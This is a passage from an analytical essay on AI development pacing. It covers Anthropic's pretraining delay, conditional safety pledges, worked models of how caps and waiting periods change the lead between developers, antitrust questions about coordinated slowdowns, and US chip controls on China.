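Some evidence suggests the pretraining delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and Tech Trenches acknowledges that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The company has also let in evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who could presumably check the dates and records if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

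It is harder to tell what the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise, but investors clearly weren't alarmed. If restraint also improves a company's reputation with customers or investors, the company gets back some of what it gives up, and others may find restraint easier to imitate. It is too early to know whether any rival will wait because Anthropic did.

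### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first version of its safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since then, 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. It would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* instead reported that the company would no longer pause if it believed it wasn't ahead of its competitors. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in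 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this approach. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to the stricter industry standards only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting them too. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace.

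One of these standards applies when AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. It requires a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic has reached the threshold, but it is close enough that the conditional promise may soon matter.

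Whether such promises can work depends on what each developer would do if it trusted the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be safer if all slowed down but does better by racing, whatever the others do. Gan's figures fit this description. A promise to slow down if others do would then achieve little without some way to enforce it.

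Carlsmith thinks the situation may be more hopeful. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if you alone rush to build superintelligence, 60 percent if your rival alone does, and 10 percent if neither of you does. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if your rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points. If a future you control is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, rushing is then worth 0.5, while holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a future you shape with your rival. So holding back is better for you if a shared future is worth at least 56 percent as much to you as one you control.

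Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each hunter will help catch the stag if the other does, but will go after a hare if the other might leave. In Gan's model, a developer that stays level with its rivals can expect only half the winner's prize, which is just under Carlsmith's cutoff. If developers agreed to share more of the prize, they might be able to trust each other without much enforcement.

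Even then, conditional promises can leave everyone waiting. If three companies each promise to slow down once the other two have, they all keep their promises whether all three slow down or none does. Somebody has to go first, and Anthropic delayed pretraining without waiting for its rivals, which makes the delay more valuable than its length suggests.

A conditional promise also works only if others believe it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke commitments people had relied on and so made later coordination harder. A rival deciding whether to slow down has to consider whether Anthropic would revise the new promise too.

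### Would someone else do it anyway?

Conditional policies depend on the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. A model's absolute risk is the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Its marginal risk is how much the total chance of a catastrophe rises because its developer goes ahead, given what others will do. A very dangerous model can add almost no marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already available.

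The strength of this argument depends on whether the companies' risks are independent. Suppose three companies are building similar models, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 27 percent with three companies and 19 percent with two, so a company that stops lowers the risk by eight percentage points even if the others continue. But if the danger is a single flaw that all such models share, the total risk is 10 percent with two companies or three, and one company stopping doesn't reduce it.

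In the shared-flaw case, each of the three companies can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, yet together they create a 10 percent risk that wouldn't exist if they all stopped. Zero marginal risk can excuse a company for not stopping alone, but it is no reason to oppose a rule that stops all three.

Rivals who would create the same danger anyway would often do so later. If the nearest rival is five months behind, a leader that holds back postpones the danger by up to five months, and safety researchers can use that time. The condition reported by The Indian Express is better in this respect because it applies only after a competitor has released a comparable model, which outsiders can check. A condition that depends on whether the company believes it is ahead is much easier to abuse, since companies under commercial pressure will tend to find reasons to think their rivals won't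 wait.

People who bear the risk may also reject the excuse on moral grounds. A burglar who says that someone else would have robbed the house has still wronged the owner. Carlsmith mentions that a developer may drop out because it finds it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it. The burglary comparison fits less well when a company really is more careful than its rivals. With Carlsmith's numbers, people would rather have the careful developer build superintelligence first, at a 50 percent risk, than its rival, at 60 percent, though they would much prefer that nobody rushed, which would put the risk at 10 percent.

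A single company can't bring about that last option, but a government can for all the companies under its authority. A company that says it can't stop alone should therefore support a law that would stop its competitors too. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill Anthropic promoted in Congress in October would have let a court halt a model only if it posed an immediate threat of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of causing damage above $1 billion. The principles Amodei published six weeks later go further. They would let officials block the training of any frontier model whose safeguards haven't kept up with its capabilities, even if no disaster was imminent.

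## Which limits close the gap, and which ones entrench the leader?

If a law binds every frontier developer, no careful company has to lose ground to a rival that doesn't slow down. But the law will still affect developers' relative positions, even if lawmakers pass it only to reduce risk. It might cap a level of capability or a rate of progress, and it might cover every developer or only the largest. These choices decide whether the gap shrinks, stays the same or grows.

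Suppose the leader is at 10 and the follower at 4 on some scale of capability, and each gains one point a month. The follower is then six points and six months behind. After a year, five kinds of limit would leave them here:

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Gap | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's level on that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 16 | 6 | 6 months |
| Ceiling at 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | none |
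| Half speed for everyone | 16 | 10 | 6 | 12 months |
| Half speed for the leader only | 16 | 16 | 0 | none |
| Freeze for everyone | 10 | 4 | 6 | forever, unless the freeze ends |
| Costly approval process | 21.9 | 13 | 8.9 | 12 months |

Under the ceiling, the leader stops after two months and the follower catches up after eight. Slowing only the leader closes the gap in 12 months. Halving everyone's speed leaves the gap at six points, but the follower now needs 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's current level. That matters if the follower is trying to sell its models, because its customers can get something better elsewhere for twice as long.

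The approval process in the last row costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.5 percent of a leader's $10 billion annual development budget, but 25 percent of a follower's $200 million budget. If each company's progress slows in proportion, the gap grows to almost nine points.

The best model reaches 16 after a year whether the law halves everyone's speed or only the leader's. So if only the most capable model is dangerous, the two rules are equally safe for that year, and reducing risk is no reason to prefer either. If weaker models are also dangerous, or if a second company with an equally capable model adds to the risk of theft, slowing everyone is safer. A rule that slows only the leader also has to apply to whichever company is in front at the time. Otherwise the follower, still at full speed, will pass the original leader in month 13.

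### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. According to Mynavi News and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they report serious incidents.
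2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and officials can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
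5. Officials can block a model that passes a capability threshold if its safeguards haven't improved to match.

The assessments, tests and evaluators mostly add costs, which companies of this size can easily afford. The waiting period and the capability standards could change how fast the leaders move.

A developer loses more by waiting if the new model would have sped up its research more. If the model would make research 10 percent faster, a 90-day wait sets the developer back about eight days, since its staff can keep using the previous model. If the model would double the speed of research, the setback is 45 days, and four such waits would erase a six-month lead over a follower that never had to wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which is a good comparison because the wait slows a developer more as AI does more of the research. Two frontier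 developers that both have to wait would stay about as far apart as before.

A follower might also gain in a way the law's supporters wouldn't like. If the leader sold access to its new model during the wait, an exempt competitor could use that model for its own research while the leader's staff could not. The same could happen under Anthropic's own 14-day wait if the company released a model before the wait ended.

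The effect also depends heavily on which developers the law covers. Suppose it halves the speed of any developer above 9. The follower reaches 9 after five months, when the leader is at 12.5. Both then move at half speed, so the 3.5-point gap between them takes the follower seven months to cover. The follower ends up closer in capability but further behind in time. If the law instead covers only developers within one point of the best model, the follower can keep moving at full speed until it is one point and two months behind.

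The second version restricts followers much less, but it lets one of them reach 14 without any limit, when the leader faced one at 10. Someone who supports the law to reduce risk should prefer a fixed line, because a model at 10 is about as dangerous whoever owns it, and should accept that the fixed line protects part of the leader's head start. Someone who mainly wants a smaller lead should prefer the line that moves. I think this is the clearest case in the debate where the two justifications lead to different laws.

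Capability standards have a less predictable effect. Suppose a threshold at 12 and a leader that needs three months to bring its safeguards up to the standard. The follower has to do the same when it reaches 12, so in the end

new gap = old gap − leader's delay + follower's delay

If the follower also needs three months, the gap returns to six points. If it can copy the leader's published methods in a month, the gap ends at four. If it has few safety researchers and needs six months, the gap ends at nine. A government that wants strict standards without entrenching the leader therefore has good reason to make leaders publish their safety methods, or to pay for research that everyone can use.

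Amodei prefers these standards to limits on computing power, but he gives no thresholds and would leave an agency to set them. He also wants federal law to be a minimum, so that states can be stricter. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks states need to be free to respond to events. But each additional set of rules adds a fixed cost, as the approval process in the table does. States can avoid most of that problem by exempting small companies, as California did in its 2025 law on frontier AI.

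### OpenAI's thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". These limits concern the gap between AI systems and humanity, so a company could violate them without being ahead of other companies. Altman and Brockman object to this gap because they think even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

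Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building anything more powerful, and the limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on how to measure progress and how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold.

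In the example, a ceiling that starts at 10 and rises by half a point a month has the same effect as halving only the leader's speed. The leader moves up with the ceiling, and the follower catches up after 12 months. But if the leading companies decide among themselves when to raise the ceiling, they could find the safeguards good enough just as a follower was about to catch up. An independent agency would have less reason to do that.

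OpenAI suggests perplexity as one of the shared measures. It reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower number is better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Pachocki admits companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons hard. Even if they all calculated it the same way, two models with equal perplexity could differ a lot after later stages of training, so a company with better methods for those stages could stay ahead at the same threshold.

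OpenAI wants common rules partly because of its position relative to competitors. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and says such a pause puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Common thresholds would let a company be careful without falling behind. But UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If only careful companies comply, the thresholds will give an advantage to those that ignore them.

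### Compute ceilings and permanent bans

A compute ceiling limits how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international version in which governments ban training runs above a threshold, keep large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective.

The ceiling on training compute would stop a rich developer from using its extra chips on a bigger training run, which would help any follower that can afford a run at the ceiling. It would not reduce differences in skill. If the leader's methods get twice as much out of each chip as a follower's, the leader will have the better model with the same compute. The leader could also use its spare chips to run more experiments or serve more customers.

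Better training methods cause a bigger problem over time, because they let developers build more capable models under the same compute ceiling. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 every year. Suppose a government sets the ceiling at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model requires today. A developer could train that model under the ceiling after just over two years at the slow end of that range, and after less than seven months at the fast end. To prevent this, the government would have to keep lowering the ceiling or restrict research into better methods. Lowering the ceiling eventually restricts smaller developers too. Restricting research could preserve the leader's advantage, because its followers would no longer be free to discover methods the leader already knows.

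Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The ban would cap how far the leader could advance, so every follower that kept improving would eventually catch up. Its supporters defend it entirely on the grounds that people couldn't control such systems, but it would also do more to eliminate leads than most proposals from critics of the leading companies.

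### The complaint from companies that are behind

When the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slowdown in September, smaller developers objected almost at once. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a freeze, he told NPR, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share" (quoted in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a slowdown that companies coordinate in private is "not a neutral safety policy", because it would lock in the companies with the most compute, money and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce US competition law, warned that locked-out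 rivals can only sell themselves to the incumbent or close.

They are right that a freeze would entrench the leader, and the table suggests that a speed limit on everybody would too. But a ceiling they haven't reached, or a limit on the leaders alone, would not. In September it was hard to tell which of these limits the executives had in mind, since the executives didn't all share a plan.

In August, before this dispute began, Amodei had answered a similar complaint from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that suit one's own company. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. He said California's law exempts companies below $500 million, and that his preferred form of pacing would restrain the very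 best models but not those catching up. He wrote that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

In the September essay, however, Amodei said that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if he meant frontier developers' advantage over each other. But Cohere would find the first reassuring and the second threatening. The November principles are closer to the August version because they leave out smaller companies.

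Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that even rules that apply only to frontier developers let incumbents write them and "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. His argument has some basis, because a small company that succeeds will eventually cross the threshold at which the rules apply. In the earlier example, the follower that had to slow down at 9 ended up further behind in time than when it started.

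Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, grants that food-safety rules are probably easier for restaurant chains to follow than for family restaurants. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though not that they would in an industry where a single training run can cost more than most companies are worth.

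The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for another reason, UA.News reports. He argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, while the argument about AI is public and most people distrust the industry. But Anthropic showed its October draft bill to legislators in private, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would have overridden some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other frontier developers had done, but weaker than a rival bill already before the House. One of Anthropic's lobbyists later promised to revise Anthropic's draft.

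None of this settles whether Anthropic is sincere, but that may not matter much for judging a law. Whatever its motives, a company can propose a rule that shrinks its lead or one that protects it. It is more useful to work out how the rule would affect a company six months behind.

Even a limit that closes the capability gap could leave the leader with more customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that if AI research becomes too risky, developers should move staff and chips from that research into safety work or products. A leader that moved its chips into products could serve more people at lower prices while the follower was still paying to catch up. That might be good for the public, but it wouldn't reassure Bellamy.

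### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

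Hindustan Times' *Violates antitrust laws* reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. By that standard, Anthropic's six-week delay and Amodei's five principles are lawful, and only an agreement between the companies would break the law.

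The subscribers may struggle to show that the companies had an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar conduct by rivals isn't enough to support such a claim, and praising an essay falls well short of promising to do what it recommends. Their case is also weaker because Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the same season, so any cartel among them hasn't been very effective.

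SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, tried to separate its part of the subscribers' lawsuit and take it to arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has refused to separate SpaceXAI's part of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether there was an illegal agreement.

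The subscribers and the smaller developers are both unhappy about a slowdown, but their interests conflict. If only the leaders slow down, subscribers get worse models than they would have had, while smaller developers such as Cohere get a chance to catch up. A freeze on everyone would hurt both groups.

### Does competition law ever object to a lead?

American competition law does not prohibit a company from leading its market. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a successful competitor, "having been urged to compete, must not be turned upon when he wins". The Supreme Court held in United States v. Grinnell (1966) that illegal monopolisation requires both monopoly power and a deliberate effort to gain or keep it, as opposed to growth through a better product, business skill or luck. Whether a company with 90 percent of a market is acting legally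 therefore depends on how it gained and kept that share.

A court therefore couldn't cap Anthropic's models just because they were five points better than OpenAI's. It would need proof that Anthropic had monopoly power and had harmed competition, perhaps by buying up chips to keep them from rivals. Even then, a cap would be an unusual remedy. After a judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, he ordered it in 2025 to share some of its search data with competitors, rather than to make its own search results worse. This kind of remedy, leveling up, narrows the gap by helping the companies that are behind.

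The European Union's 2022 Digital Markets Act goes further. It puts duties on very large platforms in advance, so that regulators don't have to prove harm to competition in each case. The Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if a service it runs, such as a search engine or an app store, has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years running, and the company has at least €7.5 billion in yearly European revenue or a market value of at least €75 billion. Gatekeepers may not, for example, rank their own products above those of rivals, and they must let users take their data elsewhere.

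This is the nearest thing in competition law to a handicap for leaders. But the thresholds measure a company's size, not its lead over the next company, so two equally large rivals could both be gatekeepers even though neither is ahead. The duties also leave a gatekeeper free to make its product as good as it can. The original list of services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models. Under the same approach, a frontier developer would have duties such as letting customers move to a competing model or giving rival apps access on fair terms. These could reduce dependence on one company, which is part of the worry about domination, without making anyone's models less capable.

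So both legal systems offer some support to a critic of a large lead, but neither supports a capability ceiling as a remedy. Both restrict what companies do with a strong position, which roughly matches the instrumental view of a lead, so a limit on capability has to come from a safety law.

### Would an antitrust waiver protect the public or the leaders?

Competition law treats agreements between competitors much more strictly than it treats one company's lead. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". The legal publication Lawfare explains that courts treat the worst of these, such as price fixing, as illegal without further inquiry, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. It calls an agreed pause in AI development a hard case. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that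 competition law might prevent such a pause.

A society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that defendants can't justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could still argue that a joint safety standard makes their products better, but if they said they agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous, that would sound a lot like the engineers' defence.

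In September Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to provide one.

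Officials from both parties were sceptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

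Kanter's answer works well for sharing information about security flaws, which a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity treats as unlikely to cause legal trouble. It works less well for an agreement on the pace of development because, as Mondaq notes, the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on pace, capabilities or release dates. Mondaq also advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep making their own decisions, which they can hardly do if they have promised each other to slow down. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but that doesn't stop private lawsuits such as the subscribers'.

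European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions, and companies don't need a special waiver to use the exemption. The agreement must produce benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some real competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society at large only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the affected consumers. A lower risk of catastrophe should pass that test, because subscribers would be among the victims. It would be harder to show that a joint slowdown is necessary to reduce the risk.

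A law imposing the limit would avoid most of these problems. The companies wouldn't need to agree, holdouts would have to comply, and US law protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. This makes Amodei's November request for legislation easier to defend than his September request for a waiver. A waiver would mainly be useful if the danger were urgent and Congress hadn't acted.

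If the government did grant a waiver, it should pay most attention to how the agreement affects companies outside it. When a few leaders slow only themselves, outsiders gain ground, just as producers outside a cartel gain when its members cut output. Leaders have little reason to accept that for long unless they are worried about the risk. They would find it hard to entrench themselves with a waiver that covered only their own speed, for a fixed period and on published terms. They could do so much more easily if the agreement also let them deny outsiders access to models, chips or data, or decide together when a newcomer was safe enough to join them.

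## Should a country slow its own developers if a rival state gains ground?

A cap on the leading developer narrows its lead. A government can also preserve a lead by holding back whoever is behind, as the United States has done to Chinese AI developers since 2022. Some people who want American companies to slow down, including Amodei, support both kinds of limit.

Holding back a follower is hard to defend on grounds of equality or priority for the worse off. Suppose chip controls lower the well-being of the follower's people from 6 to 5, while the leader's people stay at 10 and everyone else stays at 4. The total falls from 20 to 19, and the gaps between the three groups still add up to 12, because the follower's people are now further from the top but closer to the bottom. Anyone who defends the controls therefore has to show they prevent some harm, such as an attack the follower could otherwise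 carry out.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

American export policy used to follow a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that approach in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced chips. Amodei used almost the same words four years later.

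The old policy let China advance as fast as the United States as long as it stayed two generations behind, but under the new policy no gap is large enough for the United States to stop holding China back.

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips or make its own, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. BIS justified them by pointing to chips that are "critical for military advantage". Policy has wavered since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports across much of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Trump administration later let Nvidia sell the H200, a fairly powerful chip, to China with conditions.

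Chinese companies could also rent computing power from chips they couldn't buy. BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, so a company in China could train a model on American chips in, say, Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

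The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it the power to make such a rule, apparently because it thought it needed legislation.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The fullest recent argument for a larger lead is *2028* (2026), published in May by Anthropic, a frontier developer. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 it is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and China is only a few months behind.

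Anthropic gives several reasons for preferring the first. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do that work instead. Within weeks, a new model can also change what an army or a team of hackers can do. If a Chinese company had built something like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have searched American infrastructure for flaws before anyone had repaired them. Finally, Anthropic thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate.

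Nearly all of Anthropic's argument for keeping a gap between the countries is instrumental, because it depends on what the Chinese government could do if the gap were smaller. Anthropic doesn't claim that the gap is good in itself, and most of the argument would disappear if China became a democracy. Unusually for an instrumental argument, it also depends on which country is ahead, so someone who accepted every step could still want to eliminate a Chinese lead of the same size.

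Models with weak safeguards are dangerous whoever is ahead. Anthropic reports that only three of China's 13 top AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of last year, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This part of the argument supports safety standards for every developer more directly than it supports a lead. If Chinese companies keep releasing models with weak safeguards, a two-year lag delays the danger by two years. That delay could be very valuable, but only if defenders use the time.

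The claim about racing is plausible for two hostile governments that can't see each other's best AI models, though formal models give conflicting results about close races in general. But Anthropic and OpenAI were only a few months apart in November. Pushing China two years back would leave the two companies just as close to each other, so the pressure to skip tests would remain unless American law removed it. Anthropic's three policy requests are to tighten chip controls, punish copying and promote exports of American AI, and none of them would remove that pressure.

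Anthropic also doesn't explain why the lead should be 12 to 24 months rather than, say, nine. In its preferred scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. People in China and most other countries would then depend on the goodwill of a government they can't vote out. A democracy is probably safer with such power than a one-party state, but the concern about domination applies to both.

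### When should a state refuse a deal that helps both sides?

Suppose the United States and China could sign an agreement that benefits both but benefits China more. Scholars of international relations spent much of the 1980s and 1990s arguing about whether a state should accept such a deal.

Realists, who think states have to rely on themselves for security, say it often shouldn't. In teaching material from the Open University, Joseph Grieco explains that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", because their survival depends on those capabilities. Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

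value of a deal = own gain − *k* × (partner's gain − own gain)

Here *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. If a deal would gain the United States 3 and China 5, it is worth 3 − 2*k* to the United States, which should refuse if *k* is above 1.5. Neoliberal institutionalists, the realists' main opponents, expected states to care mostly about their own gains, which means a *k* near zero.

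Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are more than two competitors. If China is its only rival, a state that cares only about its relative position ends up two points worse off under the deal. If there is a second rival outside the deal, the state still loses two points against China but gains three against the other rival, so on average it comes out ahead. But Snidal accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, so his argument offers little reassurance about AI, where only two countries have developers near the frontier.

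Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traces the disagreement over whether *k* is high or low to the constraints that states face rather than to different preferences. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, a partner that gains more today can use its advantage to attack tomorrow, and cooperation breaks down. If war would be too damaging to consider, the same states can cooperate. In a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Powell had left out other reasons to be sensitive to relative gains. But Powell's account makes the question easier to answer, because it treats *k* as an estimate of harm rather than a matter of taste.

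Suppose an agreement on pacing cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100 points each to the United States and China, the lower risk is worth 5 points to each. Suppose the agreement also cuts the American lead from seven months to three, and each month lost shifts half a point of security from the United States to China. The United States then gains 3 points overall and China gains 7.

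The United States should sign, even though China gains more than twice as much. The United States has already counted the harm from a smaller lead, so subtracting more for China's larger gain would count that harm twice. It should refuse only if a month of lead is worth more than 1.25 points. An official who thinks a slightly smaller lead would let China defeat the United States might well put the figure that high, but would then have to defend that claim about war.

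A state can also refuse one deal to get a better one. The political science blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that if we think of states as bargaining, all gains are relative, because states can divide whatever they are bargaining over in many ways. In the example, the United States could ask for inspections of Chinese data centres, for instance, in return for its four months.

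### What do the two governments want?

The Trump administration puts a very high value on America's AI lead over China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who also manages the AI relationship with China, said in September that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", not even the defence budget (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He ruled out a pause because "China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

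Bessent doesn't oppose every restraint. He told Congress the same month that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate", which would take both innovation and security into account, as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. That rate could be slower than the fastest possible one, but he has named no danger that would justify slowing down.

Bessent also argues, as Anthropic does, that the US lead makes China willing to negotiate. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI and said China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was in front (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). That may be partly true, but China could have other reasons to talk, including its own fear of accidents and its wish for more chips. A country that expects to fall further behind no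 matter what it signs also has less reason to sign.

Chinese officials reject the idea of a contest, at least in public. The news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *美财长大放厥词* (2026), accused Bessent of talking wildly and quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman who said in May that the two countries should work together on AI development and governance. In September, after US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, another spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength (Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc*). Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank in Beijing, said more bluntly that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". That goal concerns relative position, but a country could meet it without getting ahead.

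Amodei's position falls between a pause and a race, since he would use part of the lead for safety while trying to widen it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to get safety right.

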